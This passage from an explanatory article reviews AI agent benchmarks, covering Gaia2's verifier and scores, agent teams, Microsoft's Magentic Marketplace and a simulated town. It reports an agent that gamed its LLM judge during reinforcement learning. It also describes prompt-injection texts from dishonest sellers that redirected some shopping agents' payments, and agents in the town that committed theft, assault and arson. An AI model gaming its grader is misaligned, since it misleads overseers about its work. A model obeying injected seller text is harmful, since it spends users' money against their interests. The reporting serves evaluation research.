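Annotators therefore have to rule out the alternatives when they write the task. The cab request names the app. The Search task about friends defines a friend as anyone the user has had at least one private conversation with on Chats, with ties broken alphabetically. Few people would talk to an assistant this way. Precise requests make automatic grading practical, but they remove much of the need to guess what a person wants.

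### How accurate the verifier is

The researchers first tested the verifier by altering correct solutions and checking that its verdict changed if and only if the alteration should matter. Such tests catch only the mistakes that somebody has anticipated, so the researchers also collected 450 runs by agents built on various models and labelled each by hand with the correct verdict.

| Method | Agreement with labels | Precision | Recall |
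|---|---|---|---|
| LLM judge alone (Llama 3.3 70B) | 0.72 | 0.53 | 0.83 |
| ARE's verifier with Llama 3.3 70B | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| ARE's verifier with Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.89 |
| ARE's verifier with Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.89 |

Precision is the share of the runs a method passed that were successful, and recall is the share of successful runs that it passed. The figures imply that about a third of the 450 runs were successful. On that basis, ARE's verifier wrongly failed about seven runs and wrongly passed one or two, while the LLM judge alone wrongly passed about a hundred.

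Both methods used the same language model. The standalone judge received all the agent's actions and all the rules in a single prompt, and tended to accept runs too readily. ARE's verifier checks counts, order and timing with ordinary code, and uses the model only for narrow checks on wording. The verifier was somewhat stricter with a different judge model, perhaps because the researchers had tuned its prompts for Llama. Two laboratories using different judge models could therefore report slightly different scores for identical runs.

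The labels record the verdict that Gaia2's rules require. Under those rules, an agent that used Messages instead of Chats should fail, so the verifier is counted as correct when it fails that agent. The test is strong evidence that the verifier applies its rules accurately. Testing whether the rules match users' judgement would require asking people whether they were satisfied with the result.

### An agent that fooled the judge

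Agents can also learn to exploit a verifier. Meta's researchers used an early version of theirs for reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a reward, and rewarded the agent whenever the verifier passed its work. On Search scenarios, the agent learned to fill its answers with increasingly complicated code, which led the LLM judge to accept them incorrectly.

In the published example, the task was to find the contact with whom the user had the most calendar events. The judge passed a message in which the agent announced that it had found the contact but then wrote a long string of template code, full of nested conditions and counters, and never named anyone.

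Search was the easiest group to exploit because its only write action is the final message to the user. The count and order checks are trivial with one action, so the verdict depends almost entirely on the judge's assessment of that message. An agent has far fewer chances to succeed by causing the judge to err in a scenario with nine write actions.

The researchers had the judge also check whether each message is written in a sensible style, whatever the task. In later training runs, this stopped the exploit and prevented new ones. But the precision of 0.99 was measured on agents that had not trained against this verifier. Anyone using it as a reward should expect precision to fall during training, and should read a sample of the runs it passes.

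### Scores in September 2025

Froger and colleagues ran every model three times on each scenario in the same scaffold, with a limit of 200 steps. The table gives the percentage of runs that succeeded (pass@1) for ten of the sixteen entries on Meta's *Gaia2 Leaderboard*. "High", "low" and "minimal" are settings for how much GPT-5 reasons before it responds, and "Thinking" means Claude reasons at length. The overall figure also includes Agent2Agent.

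| Model | Execution | Search | Ambiguity | Adaptability | Time | Noise | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high), OpenAI | 69.2 | 79.6 | 51.9 | 40.4 | 0.0 | 35.4 | 42.1 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet Thinking, Anthropic | 62.1 | 60.6 | 27.3 | 42.1 | 8.5 | 31.2 | 37.8 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet, Anthropic | 57.9 | 59.8 | 24.2 | 38.1 | 8.1 | 27.7 | 34.8 |
| GPT-5 (low), OpenAI | 52.7 | 64.2 | 39.6 | 30.2 | 2.3 | 28.3 | 34.6 |
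| Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google | 39.2 | 57.7 | 18.1 | 17.5 | 7.3 | 20.4 | 25.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 Terminus, DeepSeek | 43.1 | 34.4 | 13.1 | 32.5 | 1.9 | 17.5 | 23.1 |
| Kimi K2, Moonshot | 34.2 | 36.0 | 8.3 | 24.0 | 0.8 | 18.8 | 20.1 |
| GPT-5 (minimal), OpenAI | 31.9 | 26.2 | 20.6 | 19.2 | 5.2 | 13.1 | 18.2 |
| Grok-4, xAI | 8.8 | 57.5 | 9.4 | 4.4 | 0.0 | 15.6 | 15.7 |
| Llama 4 Maverick, Meta | 13.8 | 14.4 | 2.1 | 5.0 | 1.2 | 6.2 | 7.4 |

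Models did best on Execution and Search, which resemble older benchmarks. The best model still failed 31% of its Execution runs and 20% of its Search runs, so Froger and colleagues were generous in calling both groups almost saturated in an April 2026 talk. The description fits the annotators' experience with Search better, because they soon struggled to write questions that the best models couldn't answer. The *ARE* paper proposes setting simple tasks in more complex environments instead of making the tasks more complicated.

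Success on those two groups did not reliably predict success on the rest. Gemini 2.5 Pro nearly matched Claude 4 Sonnet on Search but scored less than half as much on Adaptability. Grok-4 did well on Search and badly on almost all the other groups. Grok-4's scores are less certain than most because xAI's service often returned empty responses.

GPT-5's score on Ambiguity tasks rose from 20.6% at the minimal reasoning setting to 51.9% at the highest, while Claude's rose only about three points with thinking enabled. Even GPT-5 (high) missed or mishandled about half of these problems, despite explicit instructions to report them. Such a failure could mean, for example, that an assistant books the wrong one of two possible meetings after its user told it to ask.

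Agents that made more tool calls generally scored higher, and the stronger models read more before their first write action. Weaker models tended to give up after a few failed calls. The researchers take this as a sign that exploration drives success. That is plausible, but part of the correlation comes from the test's design. In multi-turn scenarios, ARE stops a run as soon as the agent fails a turn, so unsuccessful agents have fewer chances to call tools.

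### What the runs cost

GPT-5 scored higher with more reasoning, but it also cost more and took longer. Claude 4 Sonnet cost about three times as much as GPT-5 with low reasoning for nearly the same overall score, but it was much faster.

Claude cost slightly more than GPT-5 (high), even though it wrote less at each step, because it took more steps, according to Hugging Face's *Gaia2 Leaderboard Update* (2025). At each step, the scaffold sends the history of the run back to the model, and that history grows to between 100,000 and 200,000 tokens. Processing it accounts for most of the cost, so an agent can save money by thinking longer if this lets it finish in fewer steps. Thinking mode raised Claude's overall score by three points at about the same cost and speed. It raised the score of Alibaba's Qwen3-235B by four points and lowered its cost per solved scenario.

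The researchers also counted how many scenarios each model solved for less than a given amount of money. Every model solved few additional scenarios beyond a certain budget. GPT-OSS 120B, a model from OpenAI that anyone can download, was the best choice at very low budgets, although it scored only 13.7% overall.

Time limits also had a large effect. When the researchers stopped runs after 30 minutes, GPT-5 (high) lost about 10 points on Execution and 20 on Search, which brought its Search score down to roughly Claude's level. The lower score is surely the relevant one for a user waiting to hear which city most of their friends live in.

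Froger and colleagues report that an average annotator can solve every task, but more slowly than any of the models. The annotators used ARE's web interface instead of a real phone, which probably slowed them down. The selection process partly explains their perfect record, since annotator D could reject any scenario on which the others had disagreed.

### Zero on Time

GPT-5 (high) failed all three runs of every Time scenario. To find out whether its decisions or its speed caused the failures, the researchers repeated the test in ARE's instant mode, which ignores how long a model takes to respond.

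In instant mode, where thinking takes no simulated time, GPT-5 (high) rose from 0% to 34.4% on Time scenarios. This moved it from last place to ahead of Claude 4 Sonnet, which rose from 8.1% to 26.7%. Models that respond quickly, such as Llama 4 Maverick and GPT-5 (minimal), gained less. Slowness explains why GPT-5 (high) had failed the scenarios it passed in instant mode, but not why it still failed the other two-thirds.

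The researchers call the default results "inverse scaling" because models that reason better do worse on Time. The pattern is clear within the GPT-5 family, whose Time score falls from 5.2% to 2.3% to 0% as the reasoning setting rises, while its Execution score rises from 31.9% to 69.2%. It does not hold for every model in the table, since Claude 4 Sonnet Thinking had the second-highest Execution score and the highest Time score. Time scores depend on how long a model takes to respond, and some capable models were fast enough to pass occasionally.

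GPT-5 would score higher on faster chips, since response time depends on the hardware as well as the model. An agent with a tool for scheduling actions might also score higher, because at 10:01 it could schedule the cab order for 10:03:32, and the order would go out on time however long the agent then spent reasoning. Hugging Face's launch post also suggests that specialised tools could help. A score of 0% is therefore weak evidence about the model's understanding of time, but good evidence that the model, as served in September 2025 and run in this scaffold, would miss short deadlines.

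Instant mode is better for a researcher comparing how well models plan around deadlines. A company choosing a product needs realistic delays, and ideally its own servers and scaffold as well. Using the instant Time scores in Gaia2's overall average would raise GPT-5 (high) from 42.1% to 47.0% and Claude 4 Sonnet from 34.8% to 37.5%, widening the gap between them from about seven points to more than nine.

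### Several tool calls at once

Gaia2's scaffold allows only one tool call per step, which could hold agents back, especially when they have to do several things within a few seconds. Froger and colleagues therefore compared it with a scaffold that lets the model request several calls together.

| Model | Execution: one call | Execution: parallel | Time: one call | Time: parallel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
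| Claude 4 Sonnet | 57.9 | 59.7 | 8.1 | 9.5 |
| GPT-5 (low) | 52.7 | 51.7 | 2.3 | 1.0 |
| GPT-5 (minimal) | 31.9 | 34.9 | 5.2 | 6.7 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 13.8 | 7.5 | 1.2 | 2.0 |

Parallel calls saved time. On Execution, GPT-5 (low) took 13 fewer steps on average and finished 435 seconds sooner, and Claude finished 68 seconds sooner. Success rates hardly changed, except that Llama 4 Maverick's Execution score fell by almost half. GPT-5 (low) also saved an average of 207 seconds on Time scenarios but didn't pass more of them. A likely reason is that the decisive action still has to wait for one slow response, however many calls that response contains.

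The researchers conclude that the low scores come mainly from the models rather than the scaffold, but the results support only the narrower claim that allowing parallel calls does not help much. The comparison did not include GPT-5 (high), which had the most to gain from speed.

Gaia2's scaffold also discards the model's private reasoning after every step, so the model has to work out its plan again from the visible history. Froger and colleagues acknowledge that this may not suit GPT-5 and Claude, which can carry their reasoning from one tool call to the next. Both may therefore have scored lower than they would have in a scaffold designed for them.

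### How noise affected Claude

By default, each tool call in a Noise scenario has a 10% chance of failing, and ten random events occur per simulated minute, such as an email from somebody irrelevant or a new product in the shop. If a task takes 20 tool calls, the chance that none fails is only 12% (0.9²⁰). An agent has to recognise a temporary fault and try again, without being distracted by the random events.

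The researchers varied the amount of noise for Claude 4 Sonnet on the 160 Gaia2-mini scenarios.

| Noise level | None | Low | Medium (default) | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scenarios passed | 31.2% | 35.0% | 23.8% | 8.1% |

Claude clearly did worse at the highest noise level, where it passed about a quarter as many scenarios as it did without noise. The small rise at the low level is probably due to chance. All four percentages correspond to whole numbers of scenarios (50, 56, 38 and 13), which suggests one run at each level. The score from a single run of 160 scenarios has a standard error of almost four points. In the main results, which average three runs, Claude scored 27.7% at the default level instead of 23.8%.

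The paper reports the decline across models but gives figures only for Claude, so it is unclear whether other models tolerate noise better. The experiment also raised the failure rate and the number of distracting events together. A developer trying to fix the problem would need to vary them separately, because an agent that gives up after an error needs a different fix from one that loses track of its task in a crowded inbox.

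### Scores since September 2025

Hugging Face's update of 2 October 2025 added Claude 4 Sonnet Thinking, two versions of DeepSeek V3.1, Qwen3-235B in thinking mode and GPT-OSS 120B. None scored higher than GPT-5 (high). DeepSeek V3.1 Terminus, at 23.1%, replaced Kimi K2 as the best open-weight model. According to the update, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and China's GLM models were to be tested next.

Those results were not on the leaderboard as of June 2026. Its newest entry was still DeepSeek V3.1 Terminus, dated 30 September 2025, and Meta had submitted all sixteen entries. In their talk on 24 April 2026, Froger and colleagues still gave GPT-5's 42% as the best score. The published ranking therefore covers models from 2025 and doesn't show what current agents can do.

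Feng, Li and colleagues (2026) later used Gaia2 in *Proactive Agentic Orchestration* to test a system in which a main agent delegates work to helpers, and a helper can pause to ask for different tools or instructions. Across Gaia2 and two other benchmarks, the system solved 9.1% more tasks on average than the best competing arrangement. This is a relative improvement averaged over all three, so it can't be compared with the leaderboard's scores.

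New scores will also need more explanation than the old ones did, because the 800 scenarios and their correct actions are public and Meta designed the verifier to be usable as a training reward. Froger and colleagues expect models trained this way to solve Gaia2 eventually. A developer who reports 90% should say whether the model was trained on these scenarios, and ideally test it on new scenarios set on phones that were not used in training.

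## How Gaia2 tests agents that must work through other agents

A personal assistant may soon have to book a table by writing to a restaurant's own agent instead of calling a booking tool. In April 2025 Google announced a protocol for such exchanges called Agent2Agent, and a group of Gaia2 scenarios with the same name simulates them. In these scenarios, ARE replaces each app with an app-agent, which is another copy of a language model that holds the app's tools. The main agent, which serves the user, sends the app-agent messages and reads its reports, but can't call the tools or see what they return.

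Meta's researchers call the share of apps replaced by app-agents r. At r = 0 the main agent has all the tools itself, and at r = 1, the default, it has to go through an app-agent for every app. One command-line setting controls r, according to Meta's *Gaia2 and Leaderboard Submission*.

### One search task in two versions

In the Search task about which city most of the user's friends live in, a friend is anyone who has a one-to-one conversation with the user on Chats. An agent with direct access lists these conversations, looks up each person in Contacts, counts the friends in each city and sends the user the answer.

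With app-agents, the main agent might start by writing to the Chats agent: "Give me the name of everyone the user has a one-to-one conversation with." The Chats agent runs its own loop of thoughts and tool calls, then reports the names. The main agent sends them to the Contacts agent and asks for each person's city. The main agent then does the counting itself and answers the user.

The data on the phone is the same in both versions, so the verifier can check the final message against the same answer key. It can also reuse the answer key for tasks that change data, because the correct changes don't depend on which agent makes them.

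Delegation creates new ways to fail. If the Chats agent includes group chats by mistake, the main agent sees only a plausible list of names. If an app-agent's report is unclear and the main agent repeats its request, the app-agent may send the same message to a colleague twice, and the verifier will fail the run for the extra write action.

### Scores with and without app-agents

The Agent2Agent scenarios come from Gaia2-mini, which draws evenly on the five original groups, so a model's average over those groups roughly shows how it does with direct access. The table compares that average with the Agent2Agent scores that Froger and colleagues reported, in percent of runs.

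| Model | Direct access, average of five groups | Agent2Agent |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high) | 48.2 | 17.9 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet Thinking | 40.1 | 32.5 |
| GPT-5 (low) | 37.8 | 24.6 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 37.6 | 27.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 28.0 | 20.4 |
| Kimi K2 | 20.7 | 18.3 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 7.3 | 9.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4.5 | 4.6 |

The comparison is imperfect because the first column covers all 800 scenarios. Claude 4 Sonnet passed 31.2% of Gaia2-mini with direct access in the noise experiment, so much of its apparent loss may come from Gaia2-mini being harder. In their 2026 talk, Froger and colleagues said that strong models do equally well with and without app-agents. That may be true of Claude, but it is hard to reconcile with the result for GPT-5 (high), which fell by 30 points and finished below GPT-5 (low).

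The time limit on each run is a more likely cause of the fall than missed deadlines on Time scenarios, where GPT-5 (high) already scored zero and could not drop further. Each request to an app-agent starts another series of slow model responses, and a 30-minute limit had already hurt GPT-5 (high) on Execution and Search.

At the other end of the table, Llama 4 Maverick's gain of about two points is small enough to be chance.

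### What changed as r rose

Meta's researchers then varied r for two models. As they replaced more apps, Llama 4 Maverick made fewer tool errors per step. It also gained more from repeated attempts, as measured by pass@k.

The talk attributes the drop in errors to agents having fewer actions to choose from. Each app-agent chooses only from its own app's tools, on average about eight of Mobile's 101. This makes the job easier for a model that struggles to pick the right tool from a long list or to fill in its inputs correctly.

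The gain in pass@k is useful mainly to a developer who wants successful runs as training data, because a verifier can discard the failures.

Given repeated attempts, Claude 4 Sonnet reached about the same score for a given number of tokens with or without app-agents, and its rate of tool errors changed little.

### Mixed teams of Claude and Llama

By default, the main agent and the app-agents use the same model. In another experiment at r = 1, the researchers paired Claude 4 Sonnet with Llama 4 Maverick. *ARE* and the later paper both give the scores of the two mixed teams one way round in the table and the other way round in the text.

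| Main agent | App-agents | Score in the papers' table | Score in the papers' text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | Llama | 8.5% | 8.5% |
| Llama | Claude | 18.3% | 16.2% |
| Claude | Llama | 16.2% | 18.3% |
| Claude | Claude | 29.3% | 29.3% |

Whichever version is right, putting Claude in one role roughly doubled the all-Llama team's score, and putting it in both added at least another 11 points. A good main agent can't fully make up for weak app-agents, or the reverse.

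It is unclear from the results which role should get the better model, because the scores are higher with better app-agents in the table but with a better main agent in the text. The two mixed teams differ by only two points, on averages of three runs. Froger and colleagues suggest that a strong main agent could save money by directing cheaper app-agents. In this test, that arrangement scored 11 or 13 points lower than using Claude throughout, depending on whether the text or the table is correct.

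### Meta's explanation

Froger and colleagues compare a delegated subtask to an "option" in reinforcement learning, a multi-step course of action that a planner selects as a single choice. For example, the main agent makes one decision when it asks for the names of all the user's friends, although the Chats agent may need a dozen tool calls to find them. In their view, delegation helps when the main agent picks subtasks that suit the app-agents and the messages carry enough information in both directions. Otherwise, errors accumulate from one agent to the next. They add that training may have specialized some models for doing long tasks alone, in which case those models would gain little from delegation.

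This fits the results for Llama and Claude, but the researchers did not vary the quality of the subtasks or the messages, so their experiment can't test it.

App-agents also can't supply any information from the phone that a single agent with all the tools couldn't read itself. Dividing the apps takes away the main agent's direct access to that information, and even perfect messages would only restore what it lost. Any gain has to come from something else, such as shorter tool lists or less text for each agent to track.

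### Dividing the work well

Later studies of other agent teams provide a better test. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) ran nine models as single agents and in four kinds of team, on up to six benchmarks each. In the kind of team closest to Agent2Agent, an orchestrator assigns the work and combines the reports.

On financial analysis, the orchestrated team averaged 63% and the single agent 35%. The work was easy to divide, since one agent could read news about regulation while another searched company filings and a third assessed the effects on operations.

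On PlanCraft, where agents craft items in Minecraft, the same arrangement cut the score from 57% to 28%. A single agent could look up a recipe, move the materials and craft the item in three steps. The team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check the inventory, even though every agent could already see it, and used much of its budget on messages. All four kinds of team did worse than the single agent on this benchmark.

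WorkBench, a set of office tasks with 16 tools, is the benchmark most like Gaia2. The orchestrated team scored 62.1% on it, and the single agent scored 62.9%. Kim and colleagues also found that teams tended to lose efficiency on tasks with many tools. This loss may not apply to Agent2Agent, because every arrangement in their study had the same tools, whereas Gaia2 splits the tools among the app-agents.

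A good division of work can have a large effect. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026), a mathematical model of when teams help, cites an experiment in which six automated team frameworks did worse than a simple vote among independent answers in almost every case, often at more than ten times the cost. But on one task that required a lot of reading, an expert's division of the work raised GPT-5's score from 57.0 to 96.5, while the automated frameworks failed.

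Gaia2 runs also involve a lot of text, so dividing the work well might help there too. But Agent2Agent fixes the division in advance, with one agent per app, whether or not that suits the task. The question about friends' cities involves two apps, and the main agent can choose only what to ask each app's agent.

### What messages lose

The second condition in Meta's explanation, that messages carry enough information, has support from theory. By the data processing inequality, a summary can't contain more information about the answer than the material it summarises. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, argue from this that a single agent should make better use of a fixed number of reasoning tokens than a team that passes summaries around. When they gave single agents and teams the same number of tokens on questions that required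 several linked facts, the single agent did at least as well as the teams across three model families.

The inequality is about what an ideal reader could learn from the text. Real models miss information in long inputs, so a short, accurate report can still help them.

Agents can also fail when they have useful information to share. In *PACE*, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026) gave copies of an open-weight model different parts of the evidence for a four-option multiple-choice question and let them debate. They did worse than random guessing and worse than a control group that received mismatched messages. This is only one model, but it shows how badly agents can use what others tell them. The mixed-team results are consistent with this problem, since a stronger model in either role could write or interpret the messages better.

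### Why weaker models may gain more

*PACE* gives a formula that offers one reason why discussion could help a weak agent and harm a strong one. If a round of discussion corrects a fraction *a* of wrong answers and spoils a fraction *b* of right ones, an initial proportion *p* of right answers changes by (1 − *p*)*a* − *pb*. The proportion therefore rises if *p* is below *a*/(*a* + *b*) and falls if *p* is above it.

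With a = 20% and b = 10%, the threshold is 67%. A group that starts at 50% rises to 55%, while one that starts at 80% falls to 76%. The formula assumes that a and b don't depend on what the other agents believe. It also describes agents that answer the same question, so it is at most an analogy for an agent that delegates to a calendar.

In *Do More Agents Help?*, Fu, Fang and colleagues (2026) compared six team designs with a single agent, all using GPT-4.1. The debate design scored almost 10 points higher than the single agent on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, but over all ten benchmarks it scored 2 points lower and used 1.39 times as many tokens. The researchers identified preserving answers as one of the things teams need to improve.

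Kim and colleagues estimated that adding agents stops helping once a single agent succeeds on about 45% of tasks. Gaia2's results also suggest that stronger agents benefit less, but they don't fit the 45% figure, since Claude 4 Sonnet scored below it and still gained nothing from working with other agents. Kim and colleagues' own data include a similar exception on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, where the single agent averaged 34% and the orchestrated team 28%. The 45% figure is a rough guide at best, because their full statistical model explained about 37% of the variation in performance on configurations held out from the fit.

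The evidence that errors cascade is weaker. Kim and colleagues estimated from run records that coordination failures multiplied errors by a factor of 17.2 in teams whose members never communicated, and by 4.4 in teams with an orchestrator. But this factor did not predict success once they accounted for other features of the teams.

### Whether the costs were equal

Many reports of successful agent teams compare them with a single agent that answers only once. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi audited nine studies and found that teams scored on average 4.2 percentage points lower than single agents given repeated attempts or a matched budget.

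In one of those studies, a single answer was right 67.0% of the time, and a debate among five agents raised this to 71.5%. A majority vote among the five agents' first answers, before any debate, was right 74.7% of the time. The debate was therefore more accurate than a single answer but less accurate than the vote, which took less computation.

Voting suits questions with short answers, but an assistant can't send an invitation five times and keep the most common version. This result therefore applies more to Gaia2's Search tasks than to tasks that change data.

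A comparison can show that teamwork helps only if the single agent has at least as large a budget as the team, but a single agent that matches the team on the same budget or less is enough to show that it doesn't. The teams' losses on PlanCraft in Kim and colleagues' study are therefore more convincing than their gains on financial analysis. Kim and colleagues gave teams and single agents the same maximum number of steps, but estimated that teams needed 1.6 to 6.2 times as many tokens for the same performance. A single agent with those extra tokens might have closed part of the gap on financial analysis.

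### What app-agents leave out

App-agents are much simpler than the agents an assistant may meet outside the simulation. They start work when the main agent calls them, carry out a subtask and report back. They have no goals of their own, so a simulated shop's agent has no reason to push a more expensive product or hide a discount. Testing how agents handle competing interests requires a different environment, such as a simulated market.

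Using one model in every role also makes the test less varied. Two copies of a model are likely to phrase requests similarly and make the same mistakes. If the main agent wrongly counts group chats as friendships, the Chats agent may too. ARE lets developers give the app-agents a different model. A developer whose assistant will deal with other companies' agents will probably learn more from that setup than from the default score.

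## Magentic Marketplace and experiments with many agents

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) presents a simulated market, which Microsoft released as open source, for studying how agents that shop for users deal with agents that sell for businesses. Customer agents look for a business, ask it questions and pay, while business agents answer and make offers. Because the researchers invented every customer and business, they can calculate the best purchase for each customer and compare it with what the agent bought.

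### How the market works

The market is a central server, and each agent is a separate program that sends it requests. An agent first registers, then requests a list of the available actions. The five actions are search, send a text message, send an order proposal, pay, and fetch new messages. Customer agents search and pay, and business agents send proposals. Agents look up the actions while running, so a researcher can add refunds or reviews without rewriting the agents.

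Suppose a customer wants a plate of crispy flautas at a restaurant with outdoor seating and live music. The customer agent searches and gets a list of restaurants with short descriptions. It writes to some of them to ask about prices and music. A business agent replies and sends a proposal with the items and the price, which the customer agent accepts by paying. At the start, the customer agent doesn't know which restaurants can meet the request or at what price, and the business agents don't know the customer's budget.

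The researchers generated data for Mexican restaurants and for contractors. Each customer wants one to three items and one or two amenities. For each customer, a program creates several businesses that sell the wanted items at different prices. Only some of these businesses have the right amenities. A language model then writes the requests, names and descriptions. The small market has 33 customers and 99 businesses, and the medium market has 100 customers and 300 businesses.

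### What a purchase is worth

The customer's gain from a purchase, called utility, is:

utility = value × fit − price

Fit is 1 if the purchase includes every required item and amenity, and 0 otherwise. Value is twice the average price of the wanted items. If flautas cost $11 on average, the customer values a suitable meal at $22. Three invented restaurants would then compare as follows:

| Restaurant | Price | Has both amenities | Utility |
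|---|---|---|---|
| A | $9 | No | −$9 |
| B | $10 | Yes | $12 |
| C | $13 | Yes | $9 |

The best choice is B. An agent that looks only at prices picks A and leaves the customer worse off than if they had bought nothing. Consumer welfare is the sum of all customers' utilities, and it is highest when each customer buys from the cheapest business that meets every requirement.

This formula gives no value to a meal without live music. It also leaves out the sellers' income, so paying C instead of B lowers welfare by $3 even though the restaurant receives the extra money. The percentages depend on setting value at twice the average price. Buying from C achieves 75% of the best utility here, but it would achieve 87% ($20 out of $23) if value were three times the average price.

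### How close agents came to the best outcome

Bansal and colleagues ran each experiment five times. They compared the agents with three simple strategies: choosing at random among businesses with the right menu, choosing the cheapest of those, and choosing at random among those that also had the right amenities.

When a perfect search gave the agent the three best-matching businesses, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came very close to the highest possible welfare. With an ordinary keyword search, which returned pages of ten results, all the commercial models did worse but still beat the first two strategies, which ignore amenities. The agents' questions to businesses therefore probably helped. Each model faced the same customers with both searches, so the drop in welfare comes from the search stage, including the queries the agent wrote.

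Smaller open-weight models lost more when search was imperfect. Qwen3-14B did badly even with perfect search. It sometimes stopped before paying or bought without clear criteria. Other models completed purchases under the same rules, so the cause is either the model itself or a poor match between the model and its prompt.

### More results, worse purchases

The researchers then increased the number of search results from three to 100. In the medium restaurant market, welfare fell by 4.3% for GPT-4o, 44% for GPT-5 and 65.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, so its result may understate what the model could do.

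Overpaying can't easily explain a 65% fall, since even choosing the expensive restaurant in the example leaves the customer's utility only 25% below the best possible. Many agents must have bought something unsuitable or failed to buy anything.

Most models contacted only a few businesses, no matter how long the list was. Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted every business but did not make better purchases as a result. Bansal and colleagues suspect the cause is a combination of model weaknesses and market design. More conversations give the agent more text to keep track of and more chances to receive a poor offer early, which leads to a bad choice if the agent accepts early offers.

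### The first offer usually wins

A separate test checked whether agents favour the first business in a list or the first to make an offer. When the three businesses listed were identical, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose each list position about equally often, but Qwen3-4B chose the third 57.1% of the time.

The order of offers mattered much more. Every model preferred the first offer, accepting it 60% to 100% of the time. The weakest preference was GPT-4.1's in the contractor market, where it accepted the first offer 60% of the time and the third 13.3%. Those percentages match nine and two purchases out of fifteen, so the samples were probably small. The preference is clear, but the researchers' estimate that the first seller has a 10- to 30-fold advantage is imprecise.

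If the three offers were equally good, as the businesses in the list test were, the customer lost nothing by taking the first. The result shows that agents rarely compare offers, but not how much this harms their users. In a real market, this habit would reward sellers for fast replies more than for good food. A market could remove that reward by holding all offers for a minute and delivering them together. The experiments did not vary when offers were delivered, so they can't show whether agents would compare offers that arrived together.

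### Dishonest sellers

Some sellers wrote dishonest descriptions, claiming fake awards, inventing glowing reviews, or warning of food poisoning at other restaurants. Others used prompt injection, which is text disguised as an instruction to the model. In the milder version, they instructed customer agents to always choose their restaurant. In the stronger version, they made up an emergency in which competitors had an E. coli outbreak or were under FBI investigation.

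Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted nearly all the manipulation attempts. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash typically averaged fewer than one out of three possible payments to the dishonest sellers, although Gemini's average reached 1.6 under the stronger prompt injection in the restaurant market. Prompt injection often redirected every payment by GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B to the dishonest sellers. Fake awards and reviews also increased those sellers' income from these three models.

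The models differed greatly in how well they resisted manipulation under the same market rules. Better rules could still help; for example, the market could verify awards before displaying them. Resisting a few fixed texts is weak evidence of security, because a real seller could keep rewriting its description until one version worked. The simulated sellers and customers did not learn from earlier sales.

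The experiments date from 2025, and these effects may be larger or smaller in newer models. Anthropic's Project Deal tested agents with real goods. According to *Guardrails Between Agents* (Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin, 2026), Claude agents traded on behalf of 69 employees for a week and closed 186 deals. Employees represented by stronger models got better results, and those represented by weaker ones did not notice their disadvantage.

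### The simulated town that turned to crime

The company Emergence AI ran a very different experiment to see what agents do over weeks. It made headlines in 2026, including Live Science's *AI agents resorted to crime and self-destruction to survive*. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated town with more than 40 places and 120 tools, where ten agents live for 15 days. The agents receive live news and weather, keep diaries, form relationships and vote on laws. Their energy falls constantly, and they must spend credits to restore it because they die if it reaches zero.

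The rules forbid theft, violence, arson and deception, but the agents have tools for punching, stealing and burning down buildings. The builders ran five versions of the town. Four each used a single model for all ten agents, and the fifth mixed those four models. Desmarais (2026) reported the crime totals in *AI agents turned to theft, intimidation and collapse in simulated worlds*.

| Model | Agents alive at the end | Crimes |
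|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | more than 680 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 | 183 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | 2 |
| Mixed | 3 | 352 |

Akkil and colleagues report 237 punches, thefts and arsons in the mixed town. The higher figure may include other acts, such as threats, or come from a different run. The builders ran each version "several times" and published one run of each that they considered representative. They report that broad outcomes were consistent between runs but exact figures varied.

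### Time, company or instructions?

The builders explained that the models had ample time to develop distinct personalities and behaviours, Live Science reports. This does not explain the Grok town well, because its agents died within four days, after committing 183 crimes.

The builders also argue that agents adopt the habits of those around them, an effect they call "normative drift". In Shaastra's *How AI agents' societies evolve* (2026), Akkil says that both hugs and crimes tend to spread between agents. The two Claude agents in the mixed town committed three crimes in 8,168 actions, after Claude had committed none in its own town. Grok's crime rate fell from 4.6% of actions in its own town to 0.4% in the mixed one.

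Three crimes are too few to establish a change, especially since one agent, whose role was to take the risks that others avoid, committed all of them. Grok played all ten roles in the Grok town but only three in the mixed town, so a fairer comparison of its crime rates would use the same three roles in both. Roles don't explain everything, though, since the risk-taking role had a crime rate of 0.07% when Claude played it in the mixed town and 3.6% when Grok played it in the Grok town.

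Hyland-Wood and colleagues put more weight on the instructions. The builders had not released the program that runs the town, so the researchers rebuilt it from the published prompts and logs and filled it with agents based on a newer Grok model. In two of their studies, one agent, Anchor, committed 90% and 86% of the crimes. Anchor's role, copied from the original town, was to "manufacture productive conflict", and the suggested methods included physical confrontations. The original prompt also told all ten agents that punching and intimidating others would restore their influence, one of the needs they had to maintain, though it warned that violence was criminal.

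The logs of the original town also suggest that its agents died from lack of energy rather than by killing one another, according to Hyland-Wood and colleagues. In the researchers' own town, agents sometimes stopped recharging while they still had credits to pay for it.

But the Anchor role can't explain the crime in the original mixed town, where the Gemini agent playing it committed only three of the 237 crimes. Two other Gemini agents, a resource strategist and a behaviour analyst, committed 216. The rebuilt town can't show how violent the original agents were, because the researchers increased the rewards for crime until they saw at least ten crimes per simulated day. The researchers also had an interest in the outcome because they had designed the crime-prevention system they were testing. Both experiments are consistent with crime depending on the model, the role and the prompt together.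 Separating these causes would require changing one at a time.

### Why a best outcome helps

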